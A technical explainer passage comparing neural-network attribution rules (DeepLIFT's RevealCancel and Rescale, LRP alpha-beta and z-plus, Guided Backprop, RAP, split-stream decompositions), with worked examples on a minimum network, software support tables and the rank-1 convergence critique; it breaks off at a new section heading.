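RevealCancel can send attributions back through a neuron that had no effect on the output. Consider ReLU(x − 5), where x has a reference of 0 and parts of +6 and −4. The actual value of x is 2, well below the threshold of 5, so the neuron outputs 0, as it does for the reference. But the positive part alone would have brought x to 6 and the output to 1. The rule therefore gives

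- Δy⁺ = ½[1 − 0] + ½[0 − 0] = 0.5
- Δy⁻ = ½[0 − 0] + ½[0 − 1] = −0.5

If this neuron feeds the output with a weight of 1, the inputs that raised x share a score of 0.5 and those that lowered it share −0.5. Rescale sends nothing back, because the output didn't change. Checking summation-to-delta doesn't reveal the problem, since the positive and negative scores always cancel.

Shrikumar and colleagues acknowledge that Rescale may be the better choice if values below a neuron's threshold are only noise, because it suppresses them. Their example is networks that read DNA, in which the convolutional layers act as detectors for short patterns. When a detector doesn't fire, any resemblance between the input and its pattern is probably due to chance. For these networks they recommend Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected ones.

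That division of labour is sensible, but it relies on knowing what the layers do. A silent neuron isn't always noise. In i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁), the ReLU is silent at (3, 2), and the +1 and −1 that the rule sends back through it reveal the role of i₁. RevealCancel does the same arithmetic whether or not a silent neuron is noise, so it can't distinguish a neuron that some input is suppressing, where this matters to the output, from one that was never going to fire for any good reason.

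The noise probably gets worse in wide layers. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs that each contribute 0.1 or −0.1 at random. A typical result is 520 positive and 480 negative contributions, which gives a positive part of 52, a negative part of −48 and a net input of only 4. The RevealCancel multipliers are then about 0.54 for the positive part and 0.50 for the negative part. With 480 positive and 520 negative contributions, the ReLU is closed and the multipliers are about 0.50 and 0.46. RevealCancel therefore treats both neurons almost like a linear unit with a slope of one half, while Rescale uses a multiplier of 1 for the open neuron and 0 for the closed one.

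This happens because the rule calculates the neuron's output with all of its positive inputs and none of its negative ones. The neuron's input would then be 52, a value it may never come near on real data. Contributions in a trained network aren't random, so this calculation is a worst case rather than a prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues used RevealCancel at every layer of their handwritten digit classifier, where it did better than Rescale.

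### One extra neuron

The following calculation is not a published result, but it follows directly from the rules above. Take the minimum network and insert a linear neuron d = i₁ − i₂ before the ReLU:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(d)

The function is unchanged. At (3, 2), d has parts of +3 and −2 and a difference of 1. It feeds the ReLU's input with a weight of 1, so its net effect is positive, and the linear rule puts both parts on the positive side. The ReLU's input now has a positive part of 3 − 2 = 1 and a negative part of 0. With only one part, RevealCancel reduces to Rescale, and the multiplier is 1. The scores are:

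- i₁: 3 from the direct path and −3 through the ReLU, which makes 0
- i₂: −2 · 1 · (−1) = 2

This is the (0, 2) that RevealCancel was designed to avoid.

Many image networks contain a step very similar to the extra linear neuron d. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's value and adds a constant, often sits between a convolution and its ReLU, and in a trained network it is a linear step with one input. Anyone using RevealCancel on such a network should first merge the normalisation into the convolution's weights, which restores the separate positive and negative parts without changing the function.

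Merging linear steps doesn't solve the problem in general. ReLU(ReLU(z + 100) − 100) equals ReLU(z) for every z, so it can replace the ReLU in the minimum network, where z = i₁ − i₂, without creating consecutive linear steps to merge. At (3, 2), the inner ReLU is active in all four cases that the rule considers, so it passes on a positive part of +3 and a negative part of −2. The next weighted sum adds them to get +1, and the scores are again (0, 2).

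The positive and negative parts of a neuron always have the same multiplier into the next weighted sum, so RevealCancel keeps them separate across only one nonlinearity. DeepLIFT then adds them together and sorts the results by sign again. The rule can detect a conflict between a neuron's immediate inputs, but not one that an earlier neuron has already resolved. In a deep network, two input features may meet many layers before the ReLU at which their conflict matters, so I expect the rule to miss a good number of dependencies.

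Keeping the two signs apart through every layer, so that d would pass on +3 and −2 separately, would avoid the mixing but make the parts grow with each layer. The parts would also depend even more on how the network computes its function. For example, a network that computed i₁ as 4i₁ − 3i₁ would have parts four and three times as large as i₁. Mixing the signs also helps keep DeepLIFT's scores dependent on the later layers, unlike the scores from many other modified backward passes.

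### The objection from equivalent networks

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT on these grounds. They call the requirement that equivalent networks get equal scores implementation invariance. They argue that attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, regardless of how the network computes the output. In practice, a network also often has more parameters than it needs, so training may reach either of two settings that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point. The explanation shouldn't depend on which one it reaches.

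They trace the failure to the chain rule. Gradients obey it, so computing a gradient directly gives the same result as computing it through intermediate neurons. They say that ratios of finite differences don't obey it in general. The inequality they print to show this can't be right as written, because it has only one intermediate quantity, h, whose difference appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels. With a single input and a single path, finite ratios multiply correctly. The problem arises when a neuron has several inputs and the method has to divide one finite change among them.

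The two equivalent networks that get different scores under Rescale get the same scores under RevealCancel. In the first network, the last ReLU has a reference input of −1 and receives positive and negative parts of +3 and −1. In the second, it has a reference input of 0 and receives +2 and −1. In both cases Δy⁺ = 1.5 and Δy⁻ = −0.5, which are also the Shapley values and the integrated gradients. The counterexample with the inserted neuron is more relevant here because it shows that RevealCancel isn't invariant either.

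Shrikumar and colleagues could reasonably reply that invariance ensures that equivalent networks get the same scores, but not that the scores are useful. Integrated gradients gives (0, 2) for every network that computes the minimum, so it misses the role of i₁ in all of them. Someone who prefers equal shares, a choice that Sundararajan and colleagues leave open, can use the Shapley value, which is also invariant. RevealCancel approximates that value and takes little computation. On this view, differences between the scores RevealCancel gives to equivalent networks are approximation errors, and what matters is how large they are.

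I find this a convincing defence of the approach, but less so of the results. In the minimum network, one redundant neuron is enough to remove the entire advantage over Rescale, and nobody could tell from the scores. In the 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues are cautious about their own method, DeepSHAP, which relies on Rescale and has the same weakness. They suggest using it to debug models and to find scientific leads worth studying further. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to use a method with guarantees and run it to completion, or to use an inherently interpretable model.

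### Which rule the software uses

Most DeepLIFT implementations include only the Rescale rule, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a study separated positive and negative contributions.

| Software | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT repository (Keras) | Yes | Yes |
| innsight (R) | Yes, by default | Yes, with exceptions |
| Captum (PyTorch) | Yes | No |
| SHAP's DeepExplainer | Yes, averaged over references | No |
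| DeepExplain | Yes | No |

The original code is kundajelab's *DeepLIFT* repository. Users can select Rescale, RevealCancel, or a "genomics default" that combines them as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend for DNA. The maintainers tested the current version with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14, both now very old. The code supports dense and convolutional layers with a few common nonlinearities. For other architectures, the maintainers suggest SHAP, DeepExplain or Captum in the documentation, but warn that none of these has RevealCancel.

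The obstacle is partly technical. These packages work by replacing the gradient of each nonlinearity with a different factor during the ordinary backward pass. This is easy for Rescale, which needs one factor per neuron. RevealCancel needs two, one for inputs that contribute positively and one for inputs that contribute negatively. The nonlinearity receives only the sum of these contributions, so the weighted sum before it also needs special treatment.

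Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, has long listed RevealCancel as a planned addition. According to its source code as of June 2026, its DeepLIFT implementation still "supports only Rescale rule". According to the kundajelab documentation, SHAP's DeepExplainer and DeepExplain are identical to DeepLIFT with Rescale for the layer types in the original paper.

The R package innsight implements both Rescale and RevealCancel. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, compared it with existing packages on 1,600 small untrained networks, and its DeepLIFT scores nearly always matched those from the original code to within a millionth. But innsight applies RevealCancel only where the nonlinearity directly follows a linear or convolutional layer. If batch normalisation comes between them, it uses Rescale, even if the user has asked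 for RevealCancel.

Ancona and colleagues' finding that DeepLIFT closely resembles integrated gradients concerns the Rescale rule. According to the kundajelab documentation, a 2018 comparison of explanation methods for language tasks by Poerner and colleagues also used Rescale. Chen and colleagues used Rescale for most of their experiments and wrote that RevealCancel needed more empirical testing. If a study reports DeepLIFT scores from Captum or SHAP, or for a transformer, it's safest to assume they were computed with Rescale unless the paper specifies another rule.

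Even with Rescale, the way a programmer writes a function can change the scores. Captum now has a special rule for PyTorch's built-in minimum of two varying inputs. The rule averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can change from their reference values to their actual values. For inputs (3, 2) and a reference of zero, the code's formula gives (1, 1). If the programmer writes the same minimum as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), Captum applies Rescale to the ReLU and returns (0, 2).

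## Other methods that keep the signs apart

RevealCancel calculates at each neuron how much the positive and negative inputs contributed. Layer-wise relevance propagation has an older, simpler rule that fixes the shares of the two signs in advance. Most of the alternatives, including this one, change what happens to the negative part. Some reweight it, some discard it, and one carries it separately to the output.

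### Fixed shares for each sign

Bach and colleagues introduced the alpha-beta rule together with the basic rule of LRP. Suppose neuron j has relevance Rⱼ to pass down. The rule sorts the terms aᵢwᵢⱼ by sign and normalises each group by its own total:

R(i←j) = (α · [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Pⱼ − β · [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁻ / Nⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here [u]⁺ is u if u is positive and zero otherwise, and [u]⁻ is the size of u if u is negative and zero otherwise. Pⱼ and Nⱼ are the total sizes of the positive and negative terms, including the bias. The user chooses α and β so that α − β = 1. Inputs that raised the neuron's value share αRⱼ and inputs that lowered it share −βRⱼ, so the two amounts add up to Rⱼ.

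With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with terms of 5 and −4.99 passes back 2Rⱼ and −Rⱼ, where the basic rule would pass back 500Rⱼ and −499Rⱼ. The smaller values are a clear numerical improvement, but a neuron with terms of 100 and −1 also passes back 2Rⱼ and −Rⱼ, even though the negative input hardly affected it. The rule keeps the negative part but gives it a weight that doesn't depend on its size.

The condition α − β = 1 preserves total relevance only at neurons with both positive and negative contributions. If no input lowered the neuron's value, the −βRⱼ share is assigned to no input, while the inputs that raised it still receive all of αRⱼ. With α = 2, the neuron passes back twice the relevance it received.

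Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which discards negative contributions. *Playing the Network Backward* points out that two other methods use the same rule. Deep Taylor decomposition derives it by approximating each neuron's relevance with a Taylor expansion. Excitation Backprop derives it by treating the backward pass as a random walk from the network's output to its inputs, in which each step moves to one of the current neuron's inputs with probability proportional to that input's positive contribution.

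In the minimum network, i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) at (3, 2), the output receives +3 from i₁ and −1 from the ReLU. Z-plus gives the whole output of 2 to i₁ and nothing to the ReLU. Since i₂ reaches the output only through the ReLU, the scores are (2, 0), the reverse of the scores from gradient times input. This is arguably a worse mistake, because z-plus gives no credit to the input that limits the output.

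For other values of β, the output passes 2α to i₁ directly and −2β to the ReLU. The ReLU has terms of +3 and −2, so it passes α(−2β) to i₁ and −β(−2β) to i₂. Substituting α = 1 + β gives

i₁: 2α − 2αβ = 2(1 − β²)  i₂: 2β²

The usual choice of α = 2 and β = 1 therefore gives (0, 2), the same as gradient times input. A β of about 0.71 gives (1, 1), and a β of 2 gives (−6, 8). The attribution to each input depends on β, which the user picks before looking at the network.

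### Removing negative gradients

Guided Backprop discards negative signals from the gradient instead of from relevance. Deng and colleagues describe it as a combination of two filters. The ordinary gradient stops at every ReLU that is closed in the forward pass. Deconvnet, an earlier method, stops every negative gradient that arrives from the layer above, whether or not the ReLU is closed. Guided Backprop applies both filters, so a gradient passes through a ReLU only if the ReLU is open and the gradient is positive.

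In the minimum network, the gradient that arrives at the ReLU is −1. Guided Backprop sets it to zero, which leaves only the direct path and gives (1, 0). The path from i₂ has two negative weights, so its overall effect on the output is positive, but Guided Backprop removes it at the ReLU, when only one of those weights has been applied. Guided Backprop can still produce negative scores, because it does not filter the gradient after multiplying by the first layer's weights. For example, it gives (1, −1) for ReLU(i₁ − i₂) at (3, 2).

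The table compares these methods on the two earlier ways of writing the minimum, at (3, 2), with a reference of zero for methods that use one. The Guided Backprop scores are gradients, which people normally don't multiply by the input.

| Method | i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) | i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| RevealCancel | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |
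| Z-plus | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Guided Backprop | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Z-plus and Guided Backprop credit whichever input has the direct path, so their scores here depend on how the network is wired rather than on the function it computes. The 4 in the alpha-beta row comes from the doubling described above, because the ReLU in the second network is closed and nothing lowers the output. A closed ReLU still receives no relevance for any values of α and β, so the method misses inputs whose signals cancelled inside it.

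### Relevance of both signs on the same pixels

Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, tested the alpha-beta rule on photographs. They propagated the positive and negative relevance for a picture of a dog separately through VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. Both maps were strongest in the same places on the dog. When the researchers combined the maps with α = 2 and β = 1, most of the relevance cancelled, leaving a speckle of adjacent positive and negative pixels where one sign was slightly larger.

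Their explanation is that both positive and negative relevance grow with a neuron's activation. A very active neuron makes large contributions to every neuron it feeds, and some of those contributions are negative. For example, suppose neurons A and B have activations of 9 and 1, and all their weights have the same size. Both raise one later neuron, which has a relevance of 1, and both lower another, which has a relevance of 2. If no other inputs raise the first or lower the second, A receives 0.9 · 2 · 1 = 1.8 from the neuron it raises and −0.9 · 1 · 2 = −1.8 from the neuron it lowers. A and B both end up with a total of zero, although A is nine times as active.

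If the two later neurons have opposite effects on the output, the influence of a neuron like A may really cancel, as it does in y = 3a − 3a. So A's major part in the next layer's activations doesn't by itself show that it should have high relevance, although Nam and colleagues consider this clear. The speckled maps are hard to read, but this alone doesn't make them wrong.

Their remedy, Relative Attributing Propagation or RAP, changes what the sign of a score means:

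- At the last layer of weights, RAP takes the absolute value of each neuron's contribution to the predicted class and rescales these values to preserve their original total. A neuron that argued strongly against the class now has high positive relevance.
- At each earlier layer, a neuron passes its full relevance to the inputs that raised it. It also passes an extra positive amount to the inputs that lowered it, equal to its relevance times the negative share of all the contributions, N / (P + N).
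- Each layer now has too much relevance. RAP adds up the extra amounts and subtracts the total in equal parts from all active neurons in the layer, which makes the least influential ones negative.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 9 and its three inputs contribute +9, +1 and −5. RAP first gives the two positive inputs 8.1 and 0.9, and the negative input 9 · 5/15 = 3. These scores add up to 12, which is 3 more than the neuron's relevance, so RAP subtracts 1 from each, leaving 7.1, −0.1 and 2. The input that contributed −5 therefore ends up with a positive score, and the one that contributed +1 with a negative score.

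A negative score in RAP therefore means low influence rather than evidence against the prediction. This gives cleaner pictures, with the object in one colour and the background in the other, and it prevents a strong input from disappearing when its positive and negative effects cancel. But RAP keeps the size of the negative part and discards its sign, so the map can't show which pixels counted against "dog". The equal subtraction also makes a neuron's score depend on how many others in its layer are active.

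### Splitting the network in two

Another approach is to rewrite the network so that it has no negative weights, instead of changing the backward rule. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network f into two networks, g and h, with f = g − h. The split needs no retraining and leaves the predictions unchanged. Other researchers had already used the same decomposition to train networks and to fit functions to data.

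The difficulty is the ReLU, since subtraction has to happen before it. Suppose its input is a − b. The ReLU returns the larger of a − b and 0. Adding b to both options and subtracting it again afterwards changes nothing, so

ReLU(a − b) = max(a − b, 0) = max(a, b) − b

The right-hand side is again a difference of two quantities, and the subtraction can wait until the next layer. To do this throughout the network, write each weight matrix as W = W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ holds the sizes of the negative ones. Each activation is likewise a difference, a = a⁺ − a⁻. The next layer's weighted sums are

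z⁺ = W⁺a⁺ + W⁻a⁻

z⁻ = W⁻a⁺ + W⁺a⁻

A positive weight keeps a signal in its own stream, and a negative weight moves it to the other. Multiplying out (W⁺ − W⁻)(a⁺ − a⁻) shows that z⁺ − z⁻ is the original weighted sum. The new activations are max(z⁺, z⁻) in the positive stream and z⁻ in the negative stream. Each bias goes to the stream that matches its sign.

In the minimum network with non-negative inputs, the ReLU's two sums are z⁺ = i₁ and z⁻ = i₂, so its activations are max(i₁, i₂) and i₂. The output subtracts the ReLU's value, which swaps its two streams:

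g = i₁ + i₂  h = max(i₁, i₂)

The smaller of two numbers is their sum minus the larger, so min(i₁, i₂) = g − h, where g = i₁ + i₂ and h = max(i₁, i₂). At (3, 2), g = 5 and h = 3. The gradient of g is (1, 1) and the gradient of h is (1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives the ordinary gradient, (0, 1), but before the subtraction i₁ has a score of 1 in both streams.

The split also handles the cases where RevealCancel fails. Inserting the linear neuron d = i₁ − i₂ before the ReLU doesn't change g or h, because d passes on i₁ and i₂ in separate streams. Replacing ReLU(z) with ReLU(ReLU(z + 100) − 100) adds 100 to both g and h without changing their gradients. Writing the minimum as i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) gives the same g and h, although its ReLU is closed at (3, 2). A closed ReLU outputs z⁻ in both streams, so both signals continue even though their difference is zero.

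This persistence means that an input can have large scores in both streams without affecting the output. For example, the network y = 3a − 3a splits into g = 3a and h = 3a, so a has a gradient of 3 in each stream. Like the parts in RevealCancel, the streams depend on how the network is wired, and a large score in both shows only that the network uses the input somewhere in its calculation.

### Why the streams explode

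Without subtraction, each layer adds magnitudes, so values grow quickly. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs with activations of 1 and weights that are randomly 0.1 or −0.1. The ordinary weighted sum is typically about 3 in size. If both streams carry values of 1, each of the split sums is 100, and another such layer multiplies this by 100 again. In VGG-16, Zimmermann and Loho saw activations of around 10¹⁸ in the late layers. The prediction is a small difference between these numbers, and rounding errors reached about 10⁹ even though they corrected the activations at every layer.

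In the forward pass, they control the size of the activations by shifting or shrinking both streams together. Adding the same constant to both leaves their difference unchanged and doesn't affect the gradients. In most of their experiments, they multiply the activations by 0.1 whenever one exceeds 10, then adjust the two streams to restore the original difference.

The gradients also explode. Let δ⁺ and δ⁻ be the sensitivities of g to the positive and negative halves of one activation. Zimmermann and Loho prove that δ⁺ + δ⁻ equals the sum of the absolute weight products over all paths from that activation to the output, whether the ReLUs on those paths are open or closed. This sum is the same for every image, and in a deep network it can be far larger than the difference δ⁺ − δ⁻, so the raw gradients of a stream may look much the same for a dog and a teapot. Long products of non-negative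 matrices also tend to send every vector in nearly the same direction, which is known as rank-1 convergence.

The stabiliser removes part of this common amount. At each layer of the backward pass, it subtracts α(δ⁺ + δ⁻) from both δ⁺ and δ⁻. Their difference stays the same, while their sum is multiplied by 1 − 2α. This α is unrelated to the α in the alpha-beta rule, which is at least 1 and sets the share of positive contributions.

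The minimum network shows what the subtraction does to a hidden dependency. For g, the sensitivities to the halves of i₁ are 1 and 1, and those for i₂ are 1 and 0. Applying the stabiliser once, at the inputs, gives the positive halves these scores:

| α | i₁ | i₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At α = 0 nothing is subtracted, so the result is the raw gradient of g. At α = 0.5 the result is half the ordinary gradient, and i₁ vanishes again. Similarly, when the stabiliser is applied at every layer, 0 gives the raw streams and 0.5 gives multiples of the ordinary gradient. Zimmermann and Loho mostly use 0.3 or 0.4, which removes 60 or 80 per cent of the common amount at each layer. Stabilisation therefore brings back a controlled amount of the cancellation that the split was meant to avoid. With α = 0.4, only about 1/3,000 of the common amount remains after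 five layers, although the large weight products in early layers partly offset this.

### Three ways to use the streams

Zimmermann and Loho turn the split into three attribution methods:

- SplitGrad averages the stabilised sensitivities over the channels of a chosen layer, where a channel is the grid of activations from one convolutional filter.
- SplitCAM adapts LayerCAM, which multiplies each activation in a layer by its gradient, adds up the products over the channels and sets negative totals to zero. SplitCAM uses the activations and stabilised sensitivities of the streams and keeps the negative totals.
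- SplitLRP runs the basic LRP rule, with its small ε in the denominator, through both streams at once. All contributions are non-negative when the inputs are, and the rule normalises relevance at each layer, so the backward pass needs no α.

SplitLRP starts from the positive stream's output alone. In the minimum network this is g = 5, of which i₁ receives 3 and i₂ receives 2. These scores explain the sum of the inputs, not their minimum. A network that computes i₁ + i₂ has the same g, with h = 0, and gets the same scores. The two networks differ only in h, so a map that uses only g gives i₁ a nonzero score but doesn't show why i₁ matters.

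At each layer, SplitLRP produces one map for the positive halves of the neurons and one for the negative halves. Zimmermann and Loho suggest reading these as evidence for and against the prediction, and they also subtract one from the other to make a combined map. They have better support for such a reading from a different setting, in which they trained pairs of networks, g and h, from scratch on handwritten digits. They restricted both networks mostly to non-negative weights and gave h an inverted image. The gradients of g followed the strokes that were present, while those of h marked missing strokes that would have made the digit look like another one. They could not establish the same separation in the split versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, another image classifier. The gradients of g and h for VGG-16 looked very similar, as one would expect if the common amount dominates both.

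### Counting paths by sign

*Playing the Network Backward* separates the signs without changing the gradient. It describes the backward pass as a game between a positive and a negative player. The game starts at the output, with the positive player to move. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops the game or continues. If the player continues, the game moves to one of the neuron's inputs, chosen at random with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the other player.

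The players receive payoffs from the biases along the way and from the input values at the end. With these payoffs, it is optimal for both players to continue where the ReLU is open and stop where it is closed, so the paths that reach an input are the open paths of the network. Multiplying each move by the neuron's total absolute weight cancels the normalization of the probabilities, so each path is weighted by the absolute value of its weight product.

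An input then has two non-negative totals. One counts the paths that arrive on the positive player's turn, which have an even number of negative weights. The other counts the paths that arrive on the negative player's turn, which have an odd number. The gradient is the first total minus the second. At (3, 2), the totals for the minimum are:

| Network | i₁ | i₂ |
|---|---|---|
| i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
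| i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Both networks have the same gradient, but i₁ has two cancelling paths in the first and no open path in the second. The final subtraction discards this difference. Split streams give i₁ a gradient of 1 in both g and h for either network, because they let signals continue through a closed ReLU, whereas the game stops there. The game's totals are better for finding cancellation between open paths, while split streams are better for finding inputs whose effect a closed ReLU has blocked.

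Changing the game so that players choose which input to move to, and are rewarded for keeping their choices unpredictable, produces the alpha-beta rule. At the right level of unpredictability, the best strategy is to pick each input with probability proportional to its contribution. Positive and negative contributions have separate branches, with weights that depend on α and β, and taking the negative branch passes the turn to the opponent. The paper proves that the alpha-beta attribution is the output times the difference between the two players' totals. According to the paper, the work on Deep Taylor decomposition had justified z-plus but left the general rule as an open problem.

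This explains why the alpha-beta rule can fail in the same way as the gradient. In the minimum network with α = 2 and β = 1, i₁ receives α = 2 through its direct path and αβ = 2 through the ReLU, where the turn changes once. The rule subtracts the second from the first, leaving i₁ with zero. For i₂ the turn changes twice, so its total of β² = 1 counts as positive, and multiplying by the output gives 2. The rule separates the signs inside each neuron but combines them again wherever paths meet. In z-plus the negative player never gets a turn, so the rule avoids the subtraction but also gives i₂ no relevance.

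Reporting both the positive and negative totals would preserve the information, but it would require two numbers per input. The totals would still need careful interpretation, since in y = 3a − 3a, a has totals of 3 and 3 but no effect on y. Large totals that cancel are a good reason to test an input by changing it, but they can't replace the test. According to the paper, a network's architecture doesn't determine a single correct game, so other ways of counting paths could be just as legitimate.

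### One formula for three rules

Deng and colleagues compare RevealCancel, Deep Taylor and the alpha-beta rule by writing them in a common form. Each rule divides a change Δy in a neuron's output into a positive part Δy⁺ and a negative part Δy⁻. If the neuron's own attribution is A, the inputs that raised it share

(Δy⁺ / Δy) · A

in proportion to their contributions, and the inputs that lowered it share (Δy⁻ / Δy) · A in the same way. Only the choice of Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ differs. RevealCancel calculates them from the neuron's output with and without each group. Deep Taylor sets them to Δy and 0, and the alpha-beta rule sets them to αΔy and −βΔy.

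The formula can't describe a neuron with Δy = 0, where RevealCancel may still pass back scores. For all other neurons it puts the rules on one scale, because any such division amounts to choosing a β. Take an open ReLU with no bias and a reference of zero, whose positive inputs add up to P and negative ones to −N:

| Rule | β | Division of Δy = 1 when P = 3 and N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z-plus (Deep Taylor) | 0 | 1 and 0 |
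| Alpha-beta with α = 2 | 1 | 2 and −1 |
| RevealCancel | N / 2(P − N) | 2 and −1 |
| Basic LRP and Rescale | N / (P − N) | 3 and −2 |

RevealCancel is in effect an alpha-beta rule that recalculates β for every neuron, at half the value that the basic rule implies. β is close to zero when the opposing inputs are small, and it grows as the two sides become more equal. At the ReLU in the minimum network, β happens to equal 1, so RevealCancel and the alpha-beta rule agree there. Their final scores differ because RevealCancel leaves the terms of the linear output neuron at +3 and −1, while the alpha-beta rule changes them to +4 and −2.

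Deng and colleagues judge the rules by whether they give each input its own separate effect and divide the effect of an interaction only among the inputs involved. RevealCancel does both at each layer, but Deep Taylor fails because it also gives the inputs that raised a neuron all the effects of the inputs that opposed them. Deng and colleagues find a similar fault in the alpha-beta rule and call both it and Deep Taylor improper for attribution.

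The linear output neuron supports the objection to z-plus more strongly than the general theorem does. Its inputs don't interact, so +3 and −1 are the amounts that the two terms added, but z-plus assigns them 2 and 0. This is a serious problem for deciding which inputs a prediction depends on. People who use rules like z-plus to find the object in a photograph may not mind, since they need a clear picture more than correct amounts.

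## What is lost when only positive signals are passed back

The z-plus rule avoids cancellation because it never subtracts anything. But without subtraction, a map can stop depending on the output it should explain. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) compares two z-plus maps of the same photograph, made with VGG-16, one for the class "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the maps differed by less than 0.0004, so a viewer could not have used them to tell why the network preferred one animal to the other.

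### How the choice of output stops mattering

At each layer, the z-plus rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix of shares. Each column belongs to a later neuron and gives the share of its relevance that goes to each earlier neuron. All shares are zero or positive, and if there are no biases, each column adds up to 1. Take a network with two neurons per layer and the same shares at every layer:

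| | From later neuron 1 | From later neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To earlier neuron 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To earlier neuron 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose that one class starts with all its relevance on neuron 1, and another class with all of it on neuron 2.

| Layers passed | Class starting at (1, 0) | Class starting at (0, 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
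| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

The matrix turns (1, −1) into (0.3, −0.3), so the gap between the classes shrinks to 30% of its size at every layer, and about 0.24% of it remains after five layers. The relevance for both classes approaches (4/7, 3/7), the one division of relevance that the matrix leaves unchanged.

In a real network the shares depend on the activations, so they differ between layers and between photographs. The map therefore still changes with the photograph, which makes the problem easy to miss.

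If we draw the columns of the matrix as arrows, they all lie in the same quadrant, because no entry is negative, and they form the edges of a cone. Each further layer replaces every arrow with a non-negative weighted sum of the old arrows, which always lies inside the old cone. In the example, the angle between the two arrows is 33 degrees after one layer, 10 degrees after two and 0.3 degrees after five. Once the cone has narrowed to a line, every column is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank 1 and turns any relevance vector into a multiple of that vector. Changing the output can then only flip the map's sign or change its overall strength, and scaling the map for display removes any difference in strength.

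Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank 1 in this way if the matrices approach a limit and stay bounded in size. The limit must also have no all-zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if the later neurons they correspond to pass relevance to no earlier neuron in common. The identity matrix, for example, has orthogonal columns because it passes each neuron's relevance only to its counterpart in the earlier layer, so the relevance never mixes, however many layers there are.

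Their proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns. This angle can't increase, because new columns stay inside the old cone, so it must converge. Its limit must be zero, because otherwise the mixing would keep raising the cosine by at least a fixed factor until it exceeded 1, which is impossible. This argument applies to all but the excluded matrices. Hajnal and Friedland had already proved similar results for square matrices.

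Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed at which the product converges matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated this with random matrices similar in size to those of VGG-16. The product of non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, to within floating-point precision, in seven layers, even when half the entries were zero. This is much faster than in the two-neuron example because each new column averages hundreds of old ones.

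Relevance takes longer to converge in convolutional layers because each neuron reads only a small patch of the layer before. Two distant neurons therefore have no inputs in common, and their columns are orthogonal. The relevance converges first within each location, where the balance between channels becomes fixed. Later layers can still influence the strength of the relevance at each location until the patches have overlapped enough to mix the whole image.

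### Tests on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested a range of methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with six layers of weights that was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. They used 200 images and three tests.

One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the weights hold what a model has learned, so a map that doesn't depend on them is no use for debugging. Sixt and colleagues randomised the layers one after another, from the output down, and compared each new map with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. For one group of methods, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had random weights, while the other methods produced clearly different maps.

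The same two groups appeared when the researchers left the weights unchanged and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. Methods in the first group gave almost identical maps for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

In the most direct test for the narrowing cone, the researchers replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, passed it down as usual, and repeated this with other random numbers. They then measured the cosine similarity between the results at each layer, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They used five random vectors per image, for a total of 1,000 backward passes per method. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods, including z-plus, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, Guided Backprop and Deconvnet. In the small network, the median for z-plus was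 within a millionth of 1. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks.

The theorem explains only the results for z-plus, and with it Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop. It doesn't cover Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, so that the pass isn't a plain product of matrices. Nor does it cover the alpha-beta rule when β is above zero, because the rule then has negative entries. The evidence for these two methods is experimental, but the cosine test is strong evidence because it shows directly that very different starting points lead to the same result.

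Sixt and colleagues suggest that so few people had noticed the problem because nobody knows what the correct map looks like, which makes it easy to blame a strange one on the network. The standard image collections also have one labelled object per photograph, so a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. The loss may not matter much in some applications. For example, researchers have used z-plus to find evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features may be enough and there is little evidence for competing classes.

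### Why DeepLIFT passed

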